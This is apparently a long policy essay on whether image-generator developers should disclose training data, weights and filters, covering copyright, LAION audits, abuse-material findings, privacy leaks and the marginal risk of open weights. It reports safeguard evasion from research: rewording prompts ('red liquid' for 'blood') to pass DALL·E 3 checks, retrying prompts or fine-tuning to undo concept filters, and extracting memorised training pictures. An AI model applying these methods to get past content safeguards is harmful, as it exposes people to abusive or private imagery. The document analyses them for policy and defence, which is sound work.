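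Some evidence suggests that disclosing training data increases legal risk. The court's first ruling allowed the artists' claim against Stability AI to proceed but not the one against Midjourney, and EVOX based its case on LAION. In 2024, Andersen and other artists sued Google over Imagen, whose developers had named LAION-400M as one of their sources. Two companies are too few to measure the effect of disclosure, especially as both were conspicuous targets for other reasons.

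Naming a dataset probably matters most to owners of ordinary pictures. A studio can type in the name of a famous character and see whether the generator can draw it. A photographer who took a picture of a red boat frozen in ice has no such test, because Midjourney could generate a similar picture without having trained on hers. Secrecy therefore protects a developer better against photographers like her than against studios like Disney.

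### Describing the data without publishing them

The commercial case for secrecy is strongest for the pictures themselves. If they were released, a rival would get the whole collection for nothing, and a developer that had licensed pictures would probably break its contracts. A description of the dataset can reveal much less, depending on what it contains.

| What the developer publishes | What a rival gains | What a copyright owner gains |
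|---|---|---|
| Broad kinds of source | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Names of large public datasets and websites | Little, if it already uses them | Places to search, and evidence for a lawsuit |
| Names of licensors | Archives worth approaching | Some idea of which pictures came with permission |
| Exact proportions and filter settings | Possibly months of testing saved | Little |
| An answer about one picture | Almost nothing | The fact she wanted |

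A rival would benefit most from the proportions of the data mix and the filter settings, while a copyright owner mainly needs the names of the sources and answers about particular pictures. A law could require developers to disclose the names but let them withhold the settings. Sokhansanj notes that another California law, SB 53, already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, whereas xAI complains that AB 2013 has no way to mark information as confidential. Someone would need to check what developers withhold under such an exception, because they could otherwise call every source a secret.

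If a developer lets people ask whether a particular picture was in its training data, the one commercial risk is that a rival could submit millions of pictures and reconstruct the source list. Limiting the number of questions, or requiring people to show some connection to the picture, would largely prevent this.

The risk of lawsuits is harder to remove, because disclosure that helps copyright owners find their work also helps them sue. Even a developer that has done nothing unlawful has reason to worry, since winning a case can be expensive. The first company to disclose also becomes the easiest one to sue, which discourages any company from going first. Open Future suggests that developers are playing a "game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish a full summary. A company would lose less by disclosing if its competitors had to do the same.

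## The safety and privacy case for withholding

Some developers withhold parts of an image generator because people might misuse them. Google and OpenAI both gave this reason in 2022, when each announced one of the strongest text-to-image models of the time but let few or no outsiders use it.

### What Google and OpenAI said in 2022

That May, Google described Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* but released neither its code nor a public demonstration. Google's researchers wrote that people could use such models for harassment and misinformation. They also worried about what Imagen had learned from large, mostly uncurated collections of web pictures. They had trained it on about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION-400M. Google had filtered part of this material for pornography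 and toxic language, but an audit by Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had recently found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M.

In Google's own small tests, Imagen also tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The researchers concluded that it was not suitable for public use "at this time", and said they would explore a way to allow outside audits without unrestricted access.

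Birhane and her colleagues could audit LAION-400M because it was public. Nobody outside Google could audit the internal datasets, which supplied slightly more than half of Imagen's training pairs. The Imagen paper is therefore a better argument for withholding a model than for withholding its data, and it cites the LAION-400M audit as proof that dataset audits and documentation are valuable.

OpenAI had tried a compromise a few months earlier. *GLIDE* (2021), a paper on the predecessor of DALL·E 2, describes a model with 3.5 billion weights and a smaller one, with 300 million, that OpenAI's researchers prepared for release. They removed images of people, and some violent images and hate symbols, from the smaller model's training data. In their tests, it never produced a recognisable human. But when they used it with a public program that steers generators with CLIP, which had learned from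 unfiltered data, the combination produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. An older public model did about as well with the same program, so releasing the smaller model probably added little risk. The test still shows that a developer can't control what users will combine with a model.

OpenAI limited access to DALL·E 2. It invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). About 400 people could use the model at first, and only for non-commercial purposes. In May, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 more a week and asked them not to share realistic pictures that included faces.

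Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that fewer than 0.05% of the pictures users had downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible rule violations. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, or at most 15 pictures in 100,000. The rate is very low, but OpenAI had chosen many of these users itself, so we can infer little from it about what an anonymous public would do. The company opened a wider test version in July 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*.

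### Filtering and its side effects

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company also removed violent and sexual pictures from the training set. For each category, staff collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples and trained a program to tell them apart. People then labelled pictures that were hard for the program to classify, and OpenAI retrained it. The company set the cut-off to catch nearly all harmful pictures, because adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, including many more acceptable pictures than harmful ones.

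The filters increased gender bias, which OpenAI had not expected. A test model trained on unfiltered pictures drew more men than women when asked for "a ceo", and one trained on filtered pictures drew almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves may have been biased.

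To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filters had thinned out. It trained another program to guess whether a picture x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the program gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight was 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the picture counted four times. With these weights, the change in frequency shrank to about 1% for both words.

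OpenAI had better results when it filtered training data for privacy. Earlier versions of its model had sometimes copied training images. When OpenAI prompted the model with 50,000 captions from the training set, it found a few hundred copies, nearly all of them simple graphics and all with near-duplicates in the data. The company then removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and the same test produced no copies. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's images.

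A year later OpenAI evidently thought that its broad filters for sexual and violent images had removed too much. It loosened them and added narrower ones, for example for graphic sexualisation. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against pictures of women.

Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements, which are OpenAI's own, but they can study filters on public data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a filter that uses CLIP to keep pictures that match their captions, as applied to CommonPool, a public collection of image–text pairs. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and more likely to keep data from Western countries. This filter selects for quality rather than safety, but the result suggests that uneven losses are a general problem.

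#### How much protection filtering gives

Child-safety groups recommend removing all pictures of children from training sets that include adult sexual content, because a model can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow such advice. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well this filtering works. The best of more than 20 automatic methods found 94% of the children in their test pictures. At that rate, millions of pictures of children would remain in a training set of billions.

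They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons they tested a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the number of attempts a user needs to succeed with probability α is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

For a 95% chance of success, a user needs 5 attempts when the success rate r is 0.5 and 11 when it is 0.25, so a determined user can overcome a filter that halves the rate with only a few more tries. In the experiments, at most 12 prompts were enough to get the picture from a filtered model with high probability, though the children looked at least six years older. The filtered models were also worse at generating playgrounds and young women.

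Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters of this kind give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones, because fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children largely undid the filters' effect. They used an older design, Stable Diffusion 1, and fairly small datasets, so the numbers may differ for today's models. A closed service can also add other defences.

### What the two companies publish now

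Both companies now let the public use their image generators. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes one check on the request before it reaches the generator, another on the text and any uploaded pictures, and a third on the finished image. It also adds a record of origin to each image, along with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

When OpenAI tested the Sunburst model with prompts designed to produce sexual images, the system blocked 89.1% of them. Another 10.4% produced a harmless picture, and 0.52% produced a prohibited picture that would have reached the user. Most of the protection in this category thus came from blocking, which a person running downloaded weights could leave out.

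Google has made a public child-safety pledge about how it selects training data. A pledge like this is hard for outsiders to check because they can't see what the company removed.

### The argument for each ingredient

The argument is strongest for weights. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which reports tests of the company's safeguards against abuse, acknowledges that nobody can withdraw every copy of a released model if it turns out to have a flaw. Users can also modify the model or run it without the developer's filters. A company with a closed service can close an account or add a filter within hours. But closed services carry risks too. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an easy interface also helps malicious people with little technical skill.

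Publishing training images would spread any illegal or private pictures among them. A dataset of links can also lead people to such pictures, as the suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B showed. This risk is a good reason to screen a dataset before releasing it and to limit access to sensitive parts, but a weaker reason to refuse to search the dataset for a picture when the picture's owner asks.

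With the training code, someone could repeat the training without the safety filters. But most people would struggle to afford the computing, and anyone with the weights of a comparable model can fine-tune it for much less.

The risk of describing a filter depends on whether it screens prompts or training data. If a company published the exact list of words that its service blocks, users could word their prompts to avoid it. OpenAI found that people could get past checks on DALL·E 3 prompts by asking for "red liquid" instead of "blood". Training data is filtered before anyone can use the model, so publishing the filter's settings wouldn't restore the deleted pictures. It might still help someone guess what the model learned despite the filtering, or plant pictures on the web that will pass the next round of filtering.

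None of these arguments justifies withholding the number of images in a dataset, their main sources, the dates they were collected or the kinds of material removed.

Such a description can't generate an image or lead anyone to a particular private photograph. Nobody would be less safe if the photographer with the red boat learned that a developer had collected pictures from her photo-sharing site. However, naming a small website that hosts illegal or intimate pictures could send people there, so a developer should be free to leave out the name and say so.

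Safety rules for researchers call for more description. Under the NeurIPS checklist, as reproduced in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), authors who release scraped datasets should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. Safety is also a poor explanation for why OpenAI withheld the sources of DALL·E 2's training images. The company explained its filters at length but said only that the images came from the internet, although details of the filters would be more useful than the sources to someone trying to evade them.

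### Staged and gated release

Developers can also choose partial release, between secrecy and full release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. The last two examples in the table are newer than the paper.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer writes about the model | Imagen in 2022 |
| Gradual or staged | More access as time passes | Stable Diffusion in 2022 |
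| Hosted | Use through the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | DALL·E 2, seven months after launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Qwen-Image |
| Fully open | All the parts, including data and code | i1 comes close |

Developers can open hosted, cloud and downloadable models to everyone, or gate them by checking who each applicant is and why they want access. Gating works best for hosted models, because the developer can monitor how people use the model and revoke their access. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't stop them from sharing the file. Solaiman calls gated downloads technically unreliable but still considers them a useful barrier.

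Delaying the release of a model's weights gives its developer time to study misuse before taking a step that can't be reversed. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social risks takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

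A research-only licence lets people download a model but restricts what they may do with it. Black Forest Labs' licence for FLUX.2 [dev], for example, allows personal and research use, forbids unlawful uses and requires filters. Such a licence gives the company grounds to demand that a website remove a misused model. It does little to restrain an anonymous person with a copy on a home computer, because the company can't see them.

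The same methods could work for data. A developer could publish a description of the dataset immediately, let approved researchers study the images on the developer's computers, and release a screened list of links later.

### Telling safety reasons from business reasons

Critics reply that safety is a convenient excuse, because withholding weights and data also keeps them from competitors. A non-commercial licence likewise protects the developer's sales at least as well as it protects the public. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding the same components, such as training code. She also warns that closed development concentrates power in a few large companies, and that their internal critics may be unable to publish what they find.

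Outsiders can't see a company's motives, and companies often have several. Competition can also push companies towards release. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, told Vox that some of its researchers were keen to get DALL·E 2 out because others were catching up. OpenAI moved more slowly because of safety advice to start with trusted users.

A fairer test of a safety claim is whether the stated danger applies to the thing withheld. It clearly applies to model weights, even if keeping them secret is also profitable, but it hardly applies to the names of large public sources, so a company that cites safety for withholding those names owes a more specific explanation. What a company gives up is also some evidence of its motives. In 2022 OpenAI gave up training data and turned away users, which a company interested only in money would have had less reason to do. A developer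 that keeps quiet about its sources sacrifices nothing and may avoid a lawsuit. If a company says that even the explanation would be dangerous, an independent auditor could examine it in private, similar to the outside audits that Google's researchers proposed for Imagen.

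## Whether open datasets expose harm or spread it

Publishing a training set lets outsiders find illegal and private pictures in it, but it can also lead people to those pictures. LAION's datasets offer the best evidence on both effects, because many developers have used them and several teams have searched them for harmful material.

### How LAION built its datasets

LAION wanted to give researchers a public substitute for data that companies kept private. OpenAI had trained CLIP, its model for matching pictures with text, on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI looked for pairs whose text matched any of roughly 500,000 search queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query, but never released the dataset. LAION-400M matched the size of that dataset in 2021, and LAION-5B was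 14 times as large a year later.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they made the second dataset much like the first, from pictures with alt text in Common Crawl. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The team then used CLIP again to decide which pairs of pictures and text to keep.

If u is CLIP's list of numbers for a picture and v is its list for the caption, their similarity is

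s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For LAION-5B, the team lowered the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others, so an English pair that scores 0.29 qualifies for the second dataset but not the first. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English captions. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, argues that the cut-off defines the contents of LAION-5B more than anything else does.

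A CLIP score measures how well a caption fits a picture, so a pornographic picture with a crude caption can score very high. LAION used CLIP to filter out illegal material, but it kept most offensive pictures and gave each one a score for how likely it was to be unsafe, so that researchers could study ways of filtering them. It classed about 3% of the pictures as unsafe. As GenLaw points out, nobody can inspect every item in a dataset of this size. At one image-caption pair per second, a person would need about 185 years without a break to check LAION-5B.

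The dataset worked well for research. A large CLIP model that Schuhmann and colleagues trained on LAION's English pairs correctly classified 75.2% of the images in a standard ImageNet test, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's version. They recommended LAION-5B only for academic research and advised against using it in products without careful study. The advice had little effect, and Stability AI, which helped fund LAION, soon built a business on Stable Diffusion.

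Accounts differ on which other models were trained on LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) lists Midjourney and Google's Imagen among the models trained on parts of it. Google told 404 Media that Imagen was never trained on LAION-5B, and that only the first research version, which Google did not release, used LAION-400M.

### Pornography and hateful captions

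LAION-400M came with a public search page, and users soon complained of pornography in the results. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested the page in September 2021 with ordinary words for women, including words for relatives and nationalities, and got pornographic pictures, some showing rape.

The search page relied on CLIP, which might have favoured such pictures. To rule this out, the researchers downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 414 million entries and searched the text directly. They found 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, and 34% of these entries also had one of seven words associated with sex in the caption or address. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "Nun".

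These percentages are probably too high. The seven words included "hot" and "adult", which often appear in innocent text, and a simple search for "hot" would also match "photo". The researchers called for better methods. Still, LAION's own tag marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" entries as unsafe, and the pictures the researchers viewed were clearly pornographic. There was therefore little reason to trust LAION's statement that fewer than 1% of the pictures were unsafe.

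Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger dataset contains a larger share of hateful text. They compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, taking 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. A program called pysentimiento gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted particular people and that it was aggressive. The researchers then calculated a "hate content rate":

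HCR(P) = 100 × (captions with any probability above P) / (captions sampled)

With P set at 0.5, the rate was 0.298% of captions for LAION-400M and 0.344% for the larger dataset. The samples were so large that the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is statistically significant. The central estimates differ by 15%, but the paper's headline figure is an increase of nearly 12% because it compares the top of LAION-400M's interval with the bottom of the larger dataset's.

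It is less clear that size caused the increase. Birhane and colleagues mention two other possible explanations: LAION had loosened the CLIP cut-off between the two datasets, and it may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl the second time. Since LAION published the CLIP score of every pair in the larger dataset, anyone with the files could remove the English pairs below 0.3 and measure the rate again. If it fell back to about 0.298%, the looser cut-off would explain the increase.

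The same study shows why a developer can't rely on a filter that looks only at pictures. Pysentimiento rated about 6% of the captions on pictures LAION had scored as unsafe as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the other captions. But LAION had scored nearly all its pictures as safe, so most of the hateful captions were probably on pictures that had passed as safe.

Birhane and colleagues examined text partly because they lacked the computing power to study all the pictures. Downloading the English pairs takes 6.2 terabytes of storage. Publishing a dataset makes an audit possible, but auditors still need the storage and computing power to carry it out.

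### The Stanford investigation

In August 2022 somebody told Hugging Face, which hosted LAION-5B, that an entry in the dataset had a disturbing caption. A LAION engineer replied seven months later, when the link was already dead, and removed the entry. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later came across another suspicious caption in the public listing and alerted David Thiel at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse online.

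*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on digital fingerprints. Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, and a program can compare a new picture with those lists without showing it to anyone. The Stanford Internet Observatory says its researchers viewed no abuse content. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such pictures, confirmed matches where it could.

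Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected abuse images the investigation found. Thiel considered the total a significant undercount, because the lists are incomplete and many of the linked pictures had disappeared from the web. Still, the confirmed cases are about one in 5.8 million entries, and Thiel did not show how much they affected the models. He acknowledged that a model can produce such images without training on any, but wrote that the abuse images probably had some influence, especially those that appeared repeatedly.

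Victims have reason to object to abuse images in datasets, whether or not the images affect the models. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such images from the web, told 404 Media that keeping them out of any place online, including datasets, matters a great deal to the children shown.

The researchers also reported the pictures' web addresses to the Canadian centre and its American counterpart, which could then try to have the pictures taken off the web. The dataset helped with this because it consists of links, so each entry records where its picture was.

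### Photographs of children

Most private pictures in a dataset are legal, so no list of digital fingerprints exists for finding them. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2024) had to look through entries in LAION-5B. In June 2024 it reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children, and a month later, according to Information Age, 190 of Australian children. Some captions or web addresses gave a child's name, and others made it easy to work out where and when the picture was taken.

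Human Rights Watch had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. The real total is surely much higher than what it found, but nobody can say by how much, because extrapolating to the whole dataset would require a random sample and the organisation does not describe its sample as random.

Many of the photographs came from family blogs and video pages with few viewers, and Human Rights Watch could not find them through an ordinary online search. This is the group's strongest evidence that LAION-5B increased access to private pictures. Legal scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when information about them is public but hard to find, and Hong and colleagues argue that collecting such information in one place destroys that protection. A parent who posted pictures of a birthday party for relatives probably did not want strangers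 to see them, unlike the photographer of the frozen red boat.

LAION agreed to remove the photographs but said the best protection was for children and their guardians to take them off the internet. Deleting a dataset entry does leave the original online, but parents can follow LAION's advice only if they know about the problem, and they had no reason to suspect that anyone had put an old family blog into a training set.

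Human Rights Watch reported pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, and in September it confirmed in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) that LAION had removed them. LAION counts 399 links and says that many contained nothing sensitive, though it removed them all.

### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, as the Stanford findings became public. LAION (2023) wrote that EU privacy law required the immediate deletion of the abuse material, a point raised in a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner. LAION also urged everyone with a copy of either dataset to delete or clean it, but could not force them to. Stanford's researchers warned that the spread of an open dataset is hard to stop when no central body hosts the pictures.

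LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Computer security researchers normally warn whoever is responsible first, so that the problem can be fixed before others exploit it. The complaint seems fair, but LAION had known of the danger since at least 2021, when its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to eliminate such links and that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

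LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Two child-protection organisations had given it about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION had computed fingerprints of the pictures in its own dataset in early 2023, because of a study by Nicholas Carlini and others on how people could tamper with training data. It could therefore find matches without opening any links.

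LAION found 2,236 matching links. It removed them together with tens of millions of other entries, partly so that the removals would not reveal which links led to the illegal pictures. The new dataset has about 5.5 billion pairs. People who want it must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound and cites it against claims of many thousands. The bound holds only for images the organisations already knew about, because a fingerprint list can't reveal an abuse image that nobody has reported. Thiel's warning about an undercount concerned these unreported images, so it is compatible with LAION's bound.

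#### What researchers lost

For more than eight months, researchers had no official copy of the most widely used open image dataset. The full effect is hard to measure, but LAION's search page and Have I Been Trained both went offline. Nobody can now repeat the audits by Birhane and colleagues on official copies of the datasets they studied. A team that wants to repeat the training of an early Stable Diffusion model must choose between a withdrawn dataset, which authors should avoid under the NeurIPS ethics code, and a new one with about 5% fewer image-text pairs.

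The withdrawal hurt exact replication more than new research. The missing pairs probably matter little for training a new model, and research has continued. MOSS-Image uses nearly 2 billion records from Re-LAION, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still calls the LAION family the most common open replacement for CLIP's data.

Models already trained on the original dataset did not change. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in the summer of 2024, but other people already had copies.

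### CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion image-text pairs, more than twice as many as LAION-5B. Like LAION-5B, it is a list of links, and its creators say the two overlap substantially because both come from Common Crawl. They removed images and text that their filters flagged as unsafe. They also took more care over privacy than LAION-5B's creators did, supplying a download program that blurs faces by default.

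Hong and colleagues audited the dataset in 2025 and still found credit card and passport numbers. They estimate that it contains at least 136,000 pictures of people's résumés. That is only about one picture in 94,000, but a single résumé can reveal someone's address, employer and telephone number.

Blurring worked badly at this scale. CommonPool's creators found in testing that their face detector caught 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.8% for Amazon's commercial detector. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool's detector missed real faces in at least 100 million pictures. Anyone downloading the dataset can also turn the blurring off. To make blurring possible, the creators had to publish the position of every face they detected, and a user could use those coordinates to collect faces.

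People had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including smaller versions, 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote. The number of users may be lower, since one team may download the same files repeatedly. The creators intended CommonPool for academic research, but its licence permits commercial use. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any well-known commercial model was trained on it, because companies often don't disclose their training data.

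CommonPool also has the weakness that Spawning described in robots.txt opt-outs. Its download program skips a picture if the owner has tagged it against crawling, but ignores current robots.txt rules for whole websites.

EU data protection law covers personal information even when it is publicly available, while the privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt much of this public information. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should narrow such exemptions. They also prefer correcting a dataset to correcting every model built on it, which makes sense when a dataset has thousands of users. But that approach requires knowing who made the dataset and what is wrong with it.

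### Training pictures that models reproduce

Human Rights Watch reported that models can reproduce identical copies of photographs of real people, but LAION disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. When the training data is public, researchers can test this by comparing generated pictures with the originals.

Somepalli and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, counted a generated picture as a copy if it contained an object that also appeared in a training picture, identical apart from minor changes. They gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from LAION and used a copy-detection network to compare each result with about 12 million training pictures. About 1.9% of the results matched a training picture with a similarity above 0.5, a level they treated as a sign of copying. The search covered less than 1% of the training set, so it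 may have missed copies. But ordinary users rarely type a training caption word for word.

Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies of the whole picture. They compared a training picture x with a generated picture y at each of their n pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted y as a copy if

√( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n ) ≤ 0.15

For "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (2023), researchers took the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all. If the model has memorised a picture, many of the 500 results look nearly the same, so the researchers searched for such clusters and compared them with the originals. Automatic comparison identified 94 copied training pictures, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. More than half of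 them showed a recognisable person.

LAION's denial was thus too sweeping, although copying was rare. The researchers got copies of only about 3 in 10,000 of the pictures they tried, even though they had picked the ones most likely to be copied. Hong and colleagues cite more than a thousand copies from this study, but most came from small models that the researchers had trained on tiny pictures.

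Most of the pictures that Stable Diffusion copied appeared at least 100 times in its training data. This alone proves little, because the sample consisted of heavily duplicated pictures. But OpenAI's test of DALL·E 2 also supports a link between duplication and copying, since it no longer found any copies after OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the training data. Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that 700 million of LAION's English image-text pairs, nearly 30%, are duplicates. Developers who use LAION can therefore remove duplicates before they start training.

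Removing duplicates does not fully solve the problem. Carlini's team, several of whom worked at Google, also tested Imagen on 500 unusual training pictures, and it reproduced three that had appeared only once in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 pictures chosen in the same way. Imagen's training data is partly secret, so only people with access to it could have found that Imagen did worse on this test.

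Published captions also help people extract private pictures from a model, because a picture's original caption is the most promising prompt for reproducing it. Withholding captions gives limited protection. Hong and colleagues cite later work in which researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to reconstruct training pictures without the captions.

### Discovery and access

Openness clearly helped people find harm. Human Rights Watch says that it could do its research only because LAION's dataset was open, and that private datasets "continue to go unexamined". Google cited the 2021 audit when it withheld Imagen, and the audits gave child-protection organisations addresses that they could act on. Champandard read a caption that was open to anyone, and he might never have seen it if LAION had admitted only approved researchers.

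But openness was slow to get the dataset withdrawn. The withdrawal came sixteen months after the first report to Hugging Face, and people kept downloading the dataset throughout. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION could have used a method like his before publishing. PetaPixel quotes his view that such a dataset should not have been "open-sourced without a lot more rigorous attention", though he did not object to research on it. LAION now recommends that anyone who builds a dataset from the web obtain fingerprint lists and check the data against them.

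The evidence that LAION spread harm is strong for private pictures and weaker for illegal ones. Family photographs that ordinary search engines did not find became searchable by caption and by face. The abuse images were already on the public web, and none of these audits measured how often people reached them through LAION. However, a developer who downloaded the pictures to train a model would have unknowingly copied some of the illegal ones, which spreads them even if nobody looked at them.

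Open datasets can both expose harm and spread it, but neither effect shows that closed datasets are cleaner. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford scanned only LAION's dataset for its study, and that OpenAI said at the time it did not use LAION. That statement leaves unclear what OpenAI itself collected from the web.

#### What a closed training set could show

To compare the two, a child-protection organisation could use its fingerprint lists to check a company's raw collection and, separately, the pictures the company actually used for training. The company would need to publish only the counts and the dates on which it found and reported illegal pictures.

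| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Abuse images at about LAION's rate, still present during training | Secrecy hid the same harm, and openness is what exposed it in LAION's case |
| A similar rate in the raw collection, but the company had removed and reported the pictures before training | Private screening can work, and LAION's main mistake was to publish before screening properly |
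| Almost none, even in the raw collection | The choice of sources matters more than who can see the data |

The organisation could get a rough answer from a sample. At the rate that outside experts confirmed for LAION-5B, 100 million randomly chosen pictures would contain about 17 known abuse images. If the organisation found none in a sample of that size, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 100 million, about a sixth of LAION-5B's. It would have to allow for dead links, because Thiel checked LAION-5B's links after many pictures had disappeared. A company that stored its pictures in 2022 still has them all, so its rate could look higher for that reason alone.

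Counting images can't show whether publishing a link leads people to it. To test that, the organisation could compare known abuse images that LAION had listed with similar ones that a company had collected from addresses LAION had not listed. If the listed images disappeared from the web sooner, publication probably helped to get them removed. If visits to them rose after LAION released its dataset, while visits to the others did not, publication probably led people to them. The hotlines may already know when many of the images disappeared, but only the websites that hosted them would have records of the visits.

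## Whether released weights add to abuse

A dataset can lead people to existing abusive images, whereas a model's weights let them make new ones. The kinds that cause the most concern are child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means intimate images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. People clearly use open-weight models to make both, but it is harder to establish how much of this abuse keeping the weights private would have prevented.

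### The test of marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra misuse that open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools. A language model that repeats facts about a dangerous virus, for example, adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

Their test has six steps. The table gives their answers for digitally altered NCII.

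| Step | Answer for NCII |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
| Describe the risk without open weights | Already serious: people used photo editors and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Describe existing defences | Social media platforms can remove images, and a non-profit, Stop NCII, coordinates removals |
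| Look for evidence of added risk | People can adapt an open model to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use it |
| Consider new defences | Nobody can recall the general models, but sites can remove versions made for abuse |
| State the uncertainties | Abusers may move to small or encrypted platforms, and models already released will stay in use |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies against these steps, one study for each kind of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. Six did not fully cover the steps, so on their own they could not show that open weights had increased the risk to society, though this does not make their findings wrong.

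For NCII, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable, because there were already real victims and the new tools could do something the old ones could not. A closed service can also enforce its safeguards, while a person running a downloaded model can easily avoid them. For CSAM, they warned that AI-made images could overwhelm the police. They found no comparable evidence of added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but they were writing in February 2024, before today's far more capable models.

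Their conclusion about NCII is more persuasive because the 25 authors include people from Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, which all promote open models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. A new open image model might add a great deal of risk if no others existed, but it may add much less given that anyone can still obtain Stable Diffusion.

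### AI-made abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is legally allowed to view suspected abuse images, so it can count them. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). That was 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. About 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not made with AI.

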